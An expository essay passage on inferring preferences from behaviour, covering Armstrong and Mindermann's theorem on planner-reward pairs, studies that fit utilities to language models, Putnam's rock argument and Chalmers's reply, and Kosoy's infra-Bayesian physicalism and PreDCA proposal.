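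The choice of planner-reward pair also determines what counts as manipulation. If a company drugs its customers and they buy more of its product, two different pairs can fit all their purchases. In one, the customers now want the product and are buying it rationally. In the other, they want what they always wanted, but the drug has overridden their planners.

### Why simplicity doesn't exclude the odd pairs

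Results like this one usually disappear once we give more weight to simpler hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Suppose the simplest pair compatible with someone's behaviour has a program 1,000,000 bits long. A program for the person's policy needs only a few extra bits, because applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy. A few more bits turn the policy into a planner that ignores its input, and adding a reward of zero everywhere takes hardly any.

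If these additions come to 40 bits, the creature of habit has a program of at most 1,000,040 bits. The same method works for the competent pair, with a reward of 1 for following the policy and 0 for departing from it, and for its perverse counterpart. Armstrong and Mindermann call these three pairs "degenerate" and prove that their shortest programs are within a constant length of the simplest compatible pair's, however complicated the person is. The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which steps like these are short, unlike Matolcsi's contrived one.

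They also prove that every planner-reward pair has an opposite of similar length. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as if its sign were reversed. Applying −p to −R then gives the same policy as applying p to R. Suppose a man wants to be healthy and pursues health with ordinary human weakness. His behaviour also fits an account of about the same length in which he wants to be ill but pursues illness incompetently. A robot that accepted the second account would try to make him ill.

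Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the creature of habit, because its planner runs about as fast as the policy. For the other two degenerate pairs, Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch a proof, which requires planners that can read the reward function's code. They expect that requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would allow other odd pairs, such as one describing someone who acts from habit in half of all situations and greedily in the rest.

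But a constant of 40 bits isn't negligible. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight, so 40 bits would favour the shorter program by about a trillion to one. If the true pair were also the simplest, Occam's razor would pick it over the creature of habit. It would help less against the opposite pair, because "choose the lowest" is as short as "choose the highest". Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need the premise that the pair we would recognise as true is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, which they call a conjecture and argue for informally.

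### Is the true pair more complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann mainly argue that the true pair has to separate preference from bias in every decision. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what these people really wanted would have to include the size of the effect for each product. The creature of habit never makes a mistake, because nothing matters to her, so her pair contains no such information.

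The judgements we use to identify mistakes vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People also disagree about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Anyone who divides a person's behaviour into preferences and mistakes therefore relies partly on their own judgement. After thousands of years of work on human rationality, nobody has found a simple procedure for making the division.

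These arguments show that the true pair is complex, but not necessarily that it is *more* complex than the shortest program for the behaviour. For example, a chess program might score positions and search a few moves ahead. The shortest description of all its moves may well be the program itself, and we could use its scores to find the moves that a deeper search would have rejected. The description would then let us identify mistakes without having to be any longer. If brains work like this, the true pair could be the shortest description of human behaviour, including its biases.

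We could also use the argument against physics, since a "law" that lists every event in history would be only slightly more complex than the simplest combination of laws and starting conditions. Few people conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature. A defender of Armstrong and Mindermann can reply that physicists mostly need correct predictions, which any compatible pair provides, but someone trying to help a person needs to know R. It is also doubtful that the brain contains a single reward function for a short program to use, though this is a claim about how brains work, and Armstrong and Mindermann's evidence for it is indirect.

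### Looking inside Alice

The natural reply is to examine the system's internal workings instead of relying on its behaviour. This suits anyone who thinks preferences are inner states, and Armstrong and Mindermann consider it in an appendix, using a poker example. Alice has a full house, and her opponent Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice could fold and give up the hand, but she calls, which leads to a comparison of cards.

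Alice may call because she wants money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens, and hope to flatter him by letting him win. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. But suppose Alice is a program whose code we can read. If the code estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above 50%, she seems to want money. If it estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below 50%, she seems to want Bob.

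Armstrong and Mindermann answer that this works only if variables with names like "chance of winning" mean what their names suggest. The variables in a brain have no names, and whoever names them has to make the kind of assumptions that the inspection was supposed to avoid.

A defender of inner structure can reply that cause and effect limit what we can call a program's inputs. If we give Alice weak cards, the first program folds and the second still calls, so only the first uses information about her cards. Whatever we call the second program's input, it changes only with Bob's behaviour.

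Causal roles still don't fully determine what Alice wants. In the second program, a number falls when Bob looks confident, and Alice calls when it is low. The number may be her estimated chance of winning, in which case she wants to lose. Or, if she thinks confident players are bluffing, it may be her estimated chance of losing, and she calls because she wants the money. Both readings give the number the same causes and effects, so the opposite pair also arises when we look at the program's internal workings.

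Learning could distinguish them. If Alice sees Bob's cards after every hand, she should revise a forecast of losing that is usually wrong and keep a correct forecast of winning. But to use this test, we still have to assume something about her competence, namely that learning makes her beliefs more accurate. This is a much weaker assumption than a complete theory of human bias, and biologists assume something similar when they say that the heart is for pumping blood. Knowing an agent's inner structure thus greatly reduces the number of preferences it could have, provided that we can find the relevant parts, which is far easier in ten lines of code than in a brain.

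### What assumptions about planning can buy

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour that can't be learned from observation. They compare their result to Hume's claim that one can't derive an "ought" from an "is". People often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share such assumptions.

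The most common assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is that people are "noisily rational", meaning they choose each option with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If a walker goes left 88% of the time and right the other 12%, left must be worth ln(0.88 ÷ 0.12) ≈ 2 more than right. We learn how strong the preference is, which we couldn't learn from a perfectly rational walker who always went left.

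Joar Skalse and colleagues have worked out how much of a reward function can be inferred from behaviour under such assumptions. If people are noisily rational, their behaviour in one environment determines their reward function up to changes that don't affect which policy is best there. Those changes can affect which policy is best in an environment that works differently.

If the assumption is wrong, more data can make us more confident in a false answer. Suppose a man passes a bakery every evening and buys a doughnut nine times out of ten, although he tells his friends he would rather not. If we assume noisy rationality, the doughnut is worth ln 9 ≈ 2.2 more to him than going without. A year of observations would make this estimate more precise. But if the smell of the bakery temporarily adds 3 to the doughnut's appeal, going without is worth 0.8 more to him than the doughnut. Owain Evans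 and colleagues developed methods that infer particular biases, such as impatience, together with preferences, but an observer has to decide in advance which biases to look for.

Skalse and Alessandro Abate found that an observer who is wrong about a person's attitude to delay can misjudge their preferences because of that mistake alone. For example, a woman may take a cinema ticket for tonight instead of a concert ticket for next month. An observer who assumes that she doesn't mind waiting will infer that she prefers films, but she may prefer concerts and be impatient.

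### Utilities fitted to language models

Researchers can record both a language model's choices and its internal workings. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and let them answer only "A" or "B". For most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they presented the outcomes in both orders.

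They then fitted a utility to each outcome. Because the answers vary, each utility is a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

These utilities fitted the preferences of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle like the stamp collector's. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

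To look for utilities inside the models, Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of a model's internal activations, to predict the utility of an outcome while the model reads its description. As models got larger, the probes came to predict choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The researchers take this as evidence that the models represent utilities internally.

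The method depends on its own assumption about planning, that a model tends to choose what it values more. If we reverse the sign of every mean and assume that the model tends to choose what it values *less*, the fit is equally good, and a probe with the signs of its weights reversed predicts the new utilities equally well. Neither the choices nor the activations rule out this reversed interpretation, though hardly anyone would accept it. A probe also shows only that the activations contain information about the choices, not that the model uses that information to choose.

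It is also unclear whose preferences the probe finds. Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as different politicians, and it produced a different set of utilities for each. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. One network can therefore produce many preference orderings, and the one it produces by default may belong to a character it has learned to play.

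Training can change the default. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the choices of a simulated assembly of American citizens. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, while the share of open questions on which it named its highest-utility option fell only from 36.6% to 30.0%. This resembles Flint's retargeting, since training changed the model's target and the model kept most of its tendency to pursue its target. But the training didn't isolate a part of the network that holds the preferences.

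### How stable are the utilities?

Mazeika and colleagues report that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed little when the team translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or inserted long programming logs. The order of the options mattered more. When the models had no clear preference, they often chose "A" every time, or "B" every time, whichever outcome it stood for. The team interprets this as a way of expressing indifference, because treating it as a 50–50 choice made the utilities fit much better.

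Their most striking result was that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life. A critic who reran the experiment with the published code got about 6. When the critic reworded each option to say who would die as well as who would be saved, the figure fell to 1.7, and the number of Christian lives that GPT-4o would trade for one atheist life fell from 5.9 to 1.4. The rewording changed the sizes of the differences between groups but not the order of the groups.

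The critic suspected that the models took the original question to be about which piece of news they would rather hear. In Jeffrey's terms, their answers would then show the desirability of a proposition, not which of two acts they would choose. The paper's lead author confirmed that the questions were meant to compare states of the world implied by the news, and said that the new wording described different states. He agreed that the models have no single utility function, and said that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one.

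Other methods of measuring what models value have similar problems. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether the cultural values that surveys find in language models belong to the models or result from the survey's design, and reported significant limitations in the surveys. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) examined models' estimates of what other people would pay. If someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, they should pay $10 to swap the clock for the lamp. The paper concludes that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the models' estimates, though these concern people's preferences, not the models' own.

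### From choosing to acting

Two studies of newer models test whether the preferences affect what a model does. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of tasks and made them start work on the one they chose. Like Mazeika and colleagues, they found that more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. The models tended to choose shorter versions of tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, more often than shorter versions of creative ones. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Based on the fitted scores, a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one about one time in seven.

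Several models were strongly biased toward one position, and Wang and colleagues removed this bias statistically. They also cite a parallel study by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate coherence. Wang and colleagues use "preferences" to mean dispositions to choose, so their results don't show whether anything inside the models corresponds to caring.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Three other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome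 was at stake.

In 8,400 comparisons, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (ties aside), which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better entries, since those written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons against those written with the ordinary prompt. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a model's preferences motivate it outside those choices.

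One could still say that the models want what they choose, and that their planners fail to connect an essay's quality with what the sponsor funds. By Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, some planner of this kind will fit the models' behaviour. But that planner would have to be peculiar, because the models did respond when the sponsor's cause was harmful. Their entries then won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries for a competition that had no sponsor.

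## Kosoy on programs, matter and preference

Armstrong and Mindermann took for granted which system had the policy. If an agent is an abstract structure, such as a program together with a set of preferences, we also have to ask which pieces of matter realise that structure. Brains, heaters and rocks all pass from one physical state to the next, and none of them is labelled with the program it runs.

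### Putnam's rock and Chalmers's reply

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that matter realises programs too easily. He claimed that every ordinary object realises every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states by a fixed rule.

Suppose a thermostat is on at 8 o'clock, off at 9, on at 10 and off at 11. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because its surroundings constantly disturb it slightly. If we call its states at 8 and 10 "on" and its states at 9 and 11 "off", the rock has gone through the same sequence as the thermostat. With other labels, it has gone through the states of a chess program. If this is enough to realise a program, then a rock realises every agent, and defining agents as abstract structures excludes nothing.

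David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that a program's rule also covers situations that didn't occur. If the room had still been at 18 degrees at 9 o'clock, the thermostat would have stayed on. Putnam's labels cover only the states the rock went through, so they don't specify what it would have done otherwise.

Chalmers found that this requirement is still too weak for automata without inputs. A rock that contains a clock and a dial has enough distinct states to meet it, because we can assign a different run of the automaton to each setting of the dial. He therefore added a requirement about parts. The state of a real program usually has many components, such as memory cells, and how each one changes depends on others. To implement the program, an object must have a separate physical part for each component, and these parts must affect one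 another as the rule requires. A rock does not have parts that correspond to the memory cells and would affect one another in this way.

This answers Putnam, but someone who defines agents by their preferences also needs to know which of the many programs a brain implements at once is the agent, and what that agent wants. Chalmers's conditions don't settle either question.

### Preferences in a tree

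In a 2009 LessWrong discussion that raised this problem, one participant doubted any theory that could find preferences in people but not in a tree or a rock, even if the rock's preferences turned out to be ridiculous. People are made of matter too, so a theory that separates them from trees should explain where the line is instead of assuming it.

His example was a person who has just died, in 3000 BC, with no hope of revival. The body can't affect the world any more than a tree can, yet it seems to differ from a tree in what it preferred. Saying that the person would pursue goals again if he somehow recovered doesn't clearly distinguish him from a tree, because there are also imaginable circumstances in which a tree turns into something that pursues goals.

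His opponent answered that a living brain clearly runs an algorithm that compares possible actions, which a tree doesn't, and that one could in theory still recover the algorithm from a dead brain before it decays. The first participant mostly asked how to make this judgement precise, rather than denying it. He suspected that attempts to interpret a rock would reach different results depending on their starting points, while attempts to interpret a person might converge.

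Another participant argued against reading arbitrary programs into a rock. To match a rock's random jostling to a long computation, we have to add to the interpretation at every step, so a description of the rock as a computer is always longer than a plain one and predicts nothing more. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI, uses both the counterfactual test and the penalty for longer descriptions.

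### One hypothesis for physics and programs

Kosoy discussed her theory on the AI research podcast *AXRP*, in the episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). She explained that she had developed "infra-Bayesianism" to analyse learning when we can't assume that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. An agent inside the universe is always in this position, because it can't contain a full description of something larger than itself.

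An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and it judges each policy by the highest expected loss under any distribution in the set. (A loss is a utility with the sign reversed, so lower is better.) Suppose the agent knows only that between 30% and 60% of the balls in a bag are red. A bet in which it loses 10 if it draws a red ball has an expected loss of between 3 and 6, and the agent counts it as 6.

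*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) applies this to agents that regard themselves as part of the physical world. In the usual model, an agent predicts its own observations, which favours some strange hypotheses. "If my camera goes black, the laws of physics change" is a short hypothesis for an agent that describes the world in camera images, even though covering a camera should not change physics. The same hypothesis is very long in terms of particles, because it has to describe the camera, a complicated object with no special place in the laws of nature.

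Kosoy and Appel's hypotheses therefore describe the world from outside, and they cover physics and the outputs of programs together:

- Γ is the set of "computational universes". Each member, y, assigns an output to every program under consideration, whether or not it is the correct one.
- Φ is the set of possible physical states, and x is one of them.
- Θ is the hypothesis, a set of probability distributions over pairs (y, x).

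If the only program we consider is the heating controller, Γ has two members, the outputs "heat" and "wait" for today's temperature reading. In this example, Φ also has two members, the lamp being on and the lamp being off. If an electrician has wired the lamp to the controller, Θ permits only the pairs (heat, on) and (wait, off). If the lamp has nothing to do with the controller, Θ permits all four pairs. In both cases, Θ leaves open what the controller will output, although only one answer is mathematically possible.

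### The bridge transform

The bridge transform, written Br(Θ), works out from such a hypothesis which programs are running. It adds a third item, α, which is the set of computational universes that the physical state does not distinguish. When Θ is just a list of permitted pairs, the rule is simple:

(y, α, x) is possible if y is in α and Θ permits (y′, x) for every y′ in α

Suppose the wired lamp is on. The set α = {heat} passes, because Θ permits (heat, on). The set α = {heat, wait} fails, because Θ doesn't permit (wait, on). So the lamp's state settles the controller's output, which is what it means for the program to be running. With the unconnected lamp, {heat, wait} passes, so it is possible that nothing physical depends on the program's output.

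The general definition applies the same idea to probabilities. A distribution over triples belongs to Br(Θ) if y is always in α and the distribution passes the following test for every possible reassignment of the programs' outputs. We replace each y with its new value, discard the cases in which the new value is outside α, and remove α from the remaining triples. The result must belong to Θ.

A program's output may also only partly determine what happens in the world. Suppose the lamp is on 90% of the time if the controller outputs "heat" and 30% of the time if it outputs "wait". We can describe this as a mixture of two cases. In 40% of cases, the lamp is on with probability 3/4 regardless of the output. In the other 60%, it is on if the output is "heat" and off if it is "wait". Kosoy and Appel prove that the highest probability Br(Θ) allows for "the program is not running" is 1 minus the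 distance between the two distributions, here 1 − (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.4.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) illustrates the idea with 7 × 9. If a physical history is compatible with both 16 and 42 as the answer, then nobody in that history has worked out the product on a calculator or in their head, or even arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid. Any of these would have made the physical world depend on the answer.

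Unlike Chalmers, Kosoy requires only that the world depend on a program's output, however the dependence arises. A grid of pebbles has none of the working parts of a multiplication program, but it still makes the answer physically manifest. Similarly, the robot with the lookup table makes the planning robot's moves manifest without planning anything.

### What happens to the rock

The definition allows a Θ that links a rock to a chess program. For example, Θ might specify that the last digit of the rock's temperature each hour is even if the program answers "yes" to that hour's puzzle, and odd otherwise. Under that hypothesis, the rock runs the program.

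But the hypothesis makes predictions, unlike Putnam's labels, which he can choose after seeing what the rock did. We can run the chess program on a computer and compare its answers with the rock's temperature. If the two are unconnected, the chance that the first 20 answers all match is about one in a million. Someone could patch the hypothesis after each failure, but every patch makes it longer, and a prior that favours simplicity gives longer hypotheses less weight.

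The test works only for outputs we don't already know. Kosoy told a reader that if you ask whether the universe is running 2 + 2, the answer is always yes. An observer who is certain that 2 + 2 is 4 has no pair in Θ in which it is anything else, so every set α that passes the test contains only computational universes in which it is 4. Which programs are running therefore appears to depend on the observer.

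Kosoy and Appel suggest that it may be objective after all. If an observer has learned that 2 + 2 = 4, the fact is manifest in the observer's brain, and a second observer who knows this should agree that the universe contains it. That seems right about the universe, but it doesn't help with the rock, because the set α records only that a fact is manifest somewhere and doesn't give the location. We can ask about one lump of matter by letting Φ contain only the states of that lump, as we did with the lamp. But then an observer who knows the program's output will again find it manifest in every lump. Kosoy and Appel leave a formal study of the question for later.

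### Preferences over what is running

In Kosoy and Appel's theory, an agent's loss function L takes a pair (y, α), where y is what the programs output and α encodes which facts about those outputs are physically manifest. L doesn't take the physical state x or the agent's observations as input. This resembles Dai's agent, which has preferences about how programs run, but the bridge transform adds an account of what it takes for the physical world to run them.

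A selfish agent can still care about its own experiences. Suppose it cares only about being in a red room and being in a green room. Seeing a red room corresponds to the agent's own program computing what to do after the input "red". The loss function can then assign a number to each of four cases: the universe runs only this computation, only the corresponding one for green, both, or neither. The room's location in the universe doesn't matter.

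An agent that wants diamonds is harder to describe, because diamonds aren't programs. Kosoy and Appel would choose a theory of physics in which we can define "diamond", write a program that simulates that theory, and count a history as real if the universe runs the simulation of that history. The real universe may have different fundamental laws, provided that what happens in it depends on the same computations. These preferences need no translation when the agent revises its theory of physics, so they avoid the ontological crises that de Blanc describes.

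Someone still has to choose the theory that defines the diamond. A definition based on hardness and one based on molecular structure may agree in our universe but pick out different stones in another. Kosoy and Appel accept that no choice is uniquely right. They suggest that human values could similarly depend on a "theory of people" implicit in our brains, but don't say how to extract that theory.

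### How well a program serves a goal

We now have a way to find running programs, but most programs aren't agents. To measure how well a program G serves a loss function, Kosoy and Appel compare it with policies chosen at random:

g = −log Pr[L(π) ≤ L(G*)]

Here G* is the policy that G actually follows, and π is a policy drawn at random from a distribution ξ. L(π) is the worst expected loss if G's outputs were those of π, averaged over hypotheses weighted by a prior ζ. The probability is therefore the share of random policies that do at least as well as G. With base-2 logarithms, g is in bits, so if 1 policy in 1,024 does at least as well as G, g is 10. Yudkowsky's optimization power uses the same arithmetic but counts outcomes instead of policies.

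Comparing policies requires imagining that G had different outputs. Kosoy and Appel impose π only on histories that the agent really experiences, meaning that its program has also run on every earlier stage of the history. Otherwise the agent would be responsible for what a copy does after someone gives that copy false memories, and the agent could never learn anything by trusting its own memories. They call this part of the definition tentative.

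The measure needs a loss function to start from. To infer one, Kosoy adds a penalty for complexity, as carado's *PreDCA* (2022) explains in an overview of a talk she gave. With U as a utility function, the formula is

Pr[U] ∝ 2^(−K(U)) ÷ Pr[U(π) ≥ U(G*)]

where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U, and ∝ means "is proportional to". (The inequality has changed direction because higher utilities are better. The overview's prose describes the probability as that of a random policy doing worse, but the formula needs it to do at least as well.) Taking logarithms, each candidate goal gets a score of g − K(U), its fit minus its length, and one extra point makes a goal twice as probable.

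Suppose we watch a gardener and consider two goals. "Keep the garden alive" takes 6 bits to write in a toy language, and 1 random policy in 1,024 would serve it as well as hers does, so the fit is 10 bits and the score is 10 − 6 = 4. "Keep the garden alive, but save the roses first" takes 10 bits, so it scores higher only if its fit is more than 14 bits, which means that fewer than 1 random policy in 16,384 would serve it as well as hers does. If the share is 1 in 8,192, the score is 13 − 10 = 3, and this goal is half as probable as the simpler one. If the share is 1 in 65,536, the score is 16 − 10 = 6, and it is four times as probable.

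Kosoy also uses the score to measure how agent-like a program is. A table perfectly satisfies the goal of being exactly that table, but the goal has to specify every detail of the table, and its length cancels out the credit for the fit.

### PreDCA

PreDCA, short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance, is Kosoy's proposal for using this to make an AI help its user. The AI would look for the user in its own model of the world, infer what the user wants, and pursue that, without asking the user for instructions or rewards.

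The AI first looks for "precursors", agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. The engineer who switched it on is one, and so is a cat that could have chewed through the power cable. Many programs could have produced each precursor's behaviour, and the AI chooses the one with the highest score, g − K(U). It then narrows the list of precursors by requiring the user to be in close causal contact with the AI when it starts, and to have a value of g in the human range.

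The AI serves the utility function that the user had before the AI started running. This is meant to remove any incentive to change what the user wants, because the AI can't affect the past. According to carado, the formulas are definitions for the AI to make informed guesses about, and don't describe how it should work inside.

### Why running more programs had to be better

The original theory severely limits what its agents can prefer, because the bridge transform can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't. For the unconnected lamp, both {heat} and {heat, wait} pass the test. Kosoy and Appel intended this, because a closer look at any object could always reveal some small process that depends on the program.

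Suppose an agent wants a certain program, one that amounts to someone's suffering, not to run. Its loss is 1 if the program runs and 0 if it doesn't. The agent judges each policy by its worst case, and under any policy the program might be running somewhere, so every policy has an expected loss of 1. The preference therefore gives the agent no reason to choose one act over another.

This allows only preferences that favour more running programs, a requirement Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. An agent that cares about seeing red and green rooms may prefer either colour, but it must rank seeing both as best and seeing neither as worst. A selfish agent must rank its own death last and can never object to extra copies of itself. In their main construction for selfish agents, the agent's loss is that of its best-off copy, so one comfortable copy outweighs any number of miserable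 ones. For an agent that cares about the world in general, the worst possible outcome is the destruction of everything.

People don't seem to be like this, since we can easily imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel considered several responses. Humans may not be perfect physicalists, because they evolved to think of their own minds as special. Or we may never be completely sure that death is the end, in which case someone who prefers death to agony could be hoping for a better afterlife. They also considered whether the theory is wrong and whether to accept its odd consequences. A year after the post, Kosoy still regarded this problem as the strongest objection to the theory and said that every solution she knew required biting "a strange philosophical bullet".

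The suggestion about the afterlife is wrong about many people. Someone who refuses treatment at the end of a painful illness may be certain that there is no afterlife and still prefer death to living longer.

### Ogren's conservative bridge

Ogren, who credits Kosoy with the mathematics, removes the restriction by changing the transform. The "conservative" bridge transform takes the possibilities the original allows and keeps only those with as few programs running as the hypothesis permits. (A further step adds back whatever is needed to keep the agent uncertain about outputs that aren't physically manifest.) For the unconnected lamp, only {heat, wait} remains, so the controller is definitely not running.

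An agent can now want the suffering program not to run. The agent's loss is 1 in a world where something depends on the program and 0 in a world where nothing does, and the agent can act to bring about a world where nothing does. A selfish agent with many copies can also care about all of them instead of only the luckiest one.

But the conservative transform breaks a rule of good reasoning that the original transform satisfies, namely that a more informative hypothesis should never open up new possibilities. Ogren gives a counterexample with one program, whose output is 1 or 2, and a single physical state. If the hypothesis is completely uninformative, the conservative transform implies that the program is not running. If we then learn that the output is 1, it implies that the program is running, which it had previously ruled out. The original transform avoids this because it allows both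 possibilities from the beginning.

The first of these conclusions is more worrying, because it turns complete ignorance about how programs and matter are connected into certainty that they aren't. This error is dangerous in an agent that hopes to avoid causing suffering, though it does not arise under a hypothesis with a detailed account of brains. Kosoy and Appel had already considered keeping only these extreme possibilities, and expected that doing so would damage the agent's ability to learn. Ogren calls the lack of a theory of learning for physicalist agents the biggest remaining hole, so it is still unclear whether Kosoy and Appel were right.

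### The choice of language and random policies

The inferred goal depends on K(U), and therefore on the choice of programming language. In the toy language, the goal about the roses was 4 bits longer than the competing goal. In a language with a built-in command for roses, it might be shorter, so the same behaviour would support it more easily. Matolcsi raised the same difficulty about simplicity priors.

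The choice of ξ, the distribution of random policies, matters even more. A reader of carado's overview asked what happens if every sequence of actions is equally likely. Suppose the gardener makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, and a complete description of her behaviour takes 1,000 bits. The goal "do exactly what this gardener does" has a fit of 10,000 bits and a score of 9,000. Suppose also that her real goal takes only 50 bits to describe, but she makes mistakes, and 1 policy in 2^6,000 serves that goal as well as hers does. Her real goal scores only 5,950, so the observer would conclude that she wants to behave exactly as she behaves.

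Kosoy and Appel recommend a ξ that favours simple policies, which largely prevents this. The gardener's own policy then has a probability of about 2^(−1,000), so the copying goal has a fit of about 1,000 bits, which its length cancels. But the real goal's score is also limited. If a general planner takes c bits, a program combining the planner with U takes about K(U) + c bits and achieves U at least as well as the gardener does. The fit therefore can't exceed K(U) + c, and the score can't exceed c. Her real goal can beat the copying goal by at most roughly the length of a planner. Orseau and colleagues found much the same when they let every program count as a device.

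None of this is practical to compute. No program can calculate K(U) for every U, and the bridge transform's conditions must hold under every reassignment of outputs. With three yes-or-no programs, there are 8 computational universes and 8⁸, or nearly 17 million, reassignments. With ten programs, there are 1,024 universes and about 10^308 possible sets α. Any real system would therefore have to use approximations, and PreDCA depends on getting the user's goal right.

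### Where the beliefs come from

The measure g identifies preferences only by assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want. If the gardener's goal is reversed, so that she wants the garden to die, nearly every random policy serves that goal at least as well as hers does, and the fit is close to zero. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the formula excludes planner-reward pairs with a perverse planner. The assumption is sensible, but it also means that g counts regular mistakes as goals, so it classifies the man who keeps buying doughnuts against his own wishes as someone who wants them.

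The measure depends on more than outward behaviour because, as carado notes, an agent's actions can include the computations it chooses to run. If the planning robot uses a separate computer to search for routes and the robot with the lookup table doesn't, their policies differ even though they make the same moves.

Beliefs enter through ζ, the prior over hypotheses, which the observer chooses. In the earlier example, the heat pump with crossed wires kept to its old rule and drove the room away from 20 degrees. If ζ contains only the true wiring, switching the pump off or following any of a great many random policies would serve the goal of 20 degrees better than the old rule does. The goal that fits best is to get away from 20. If ζ gives most of its weight to normal wiring, the same rule is good evidence that the pump is for keeping the room at 20. The physics and the pump's behaviour are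 the same in both cases, so the belief that a positive setting warms the room comes from ζ and not from anything the observer has found in the pump.

In PreDCA, the hypotheses are the AI's. Suppose a man gives his sick dog a herb that he thinks is a cure but the AI knows is a poison. Judged by what the AI knows, he is good at making the dog ill. It is better to judge his whole policy by a broad prior that includes worlds where the herb works. If he would stop as soon as the dog got worse, his policy is good for the dog in both kinds of world, and the AI can tell that he doesn't mean to harm it. If he would keep giving the herb anyway, the verdict depends on how much weight the AI's prior gives to worlds where the herb is a cure.
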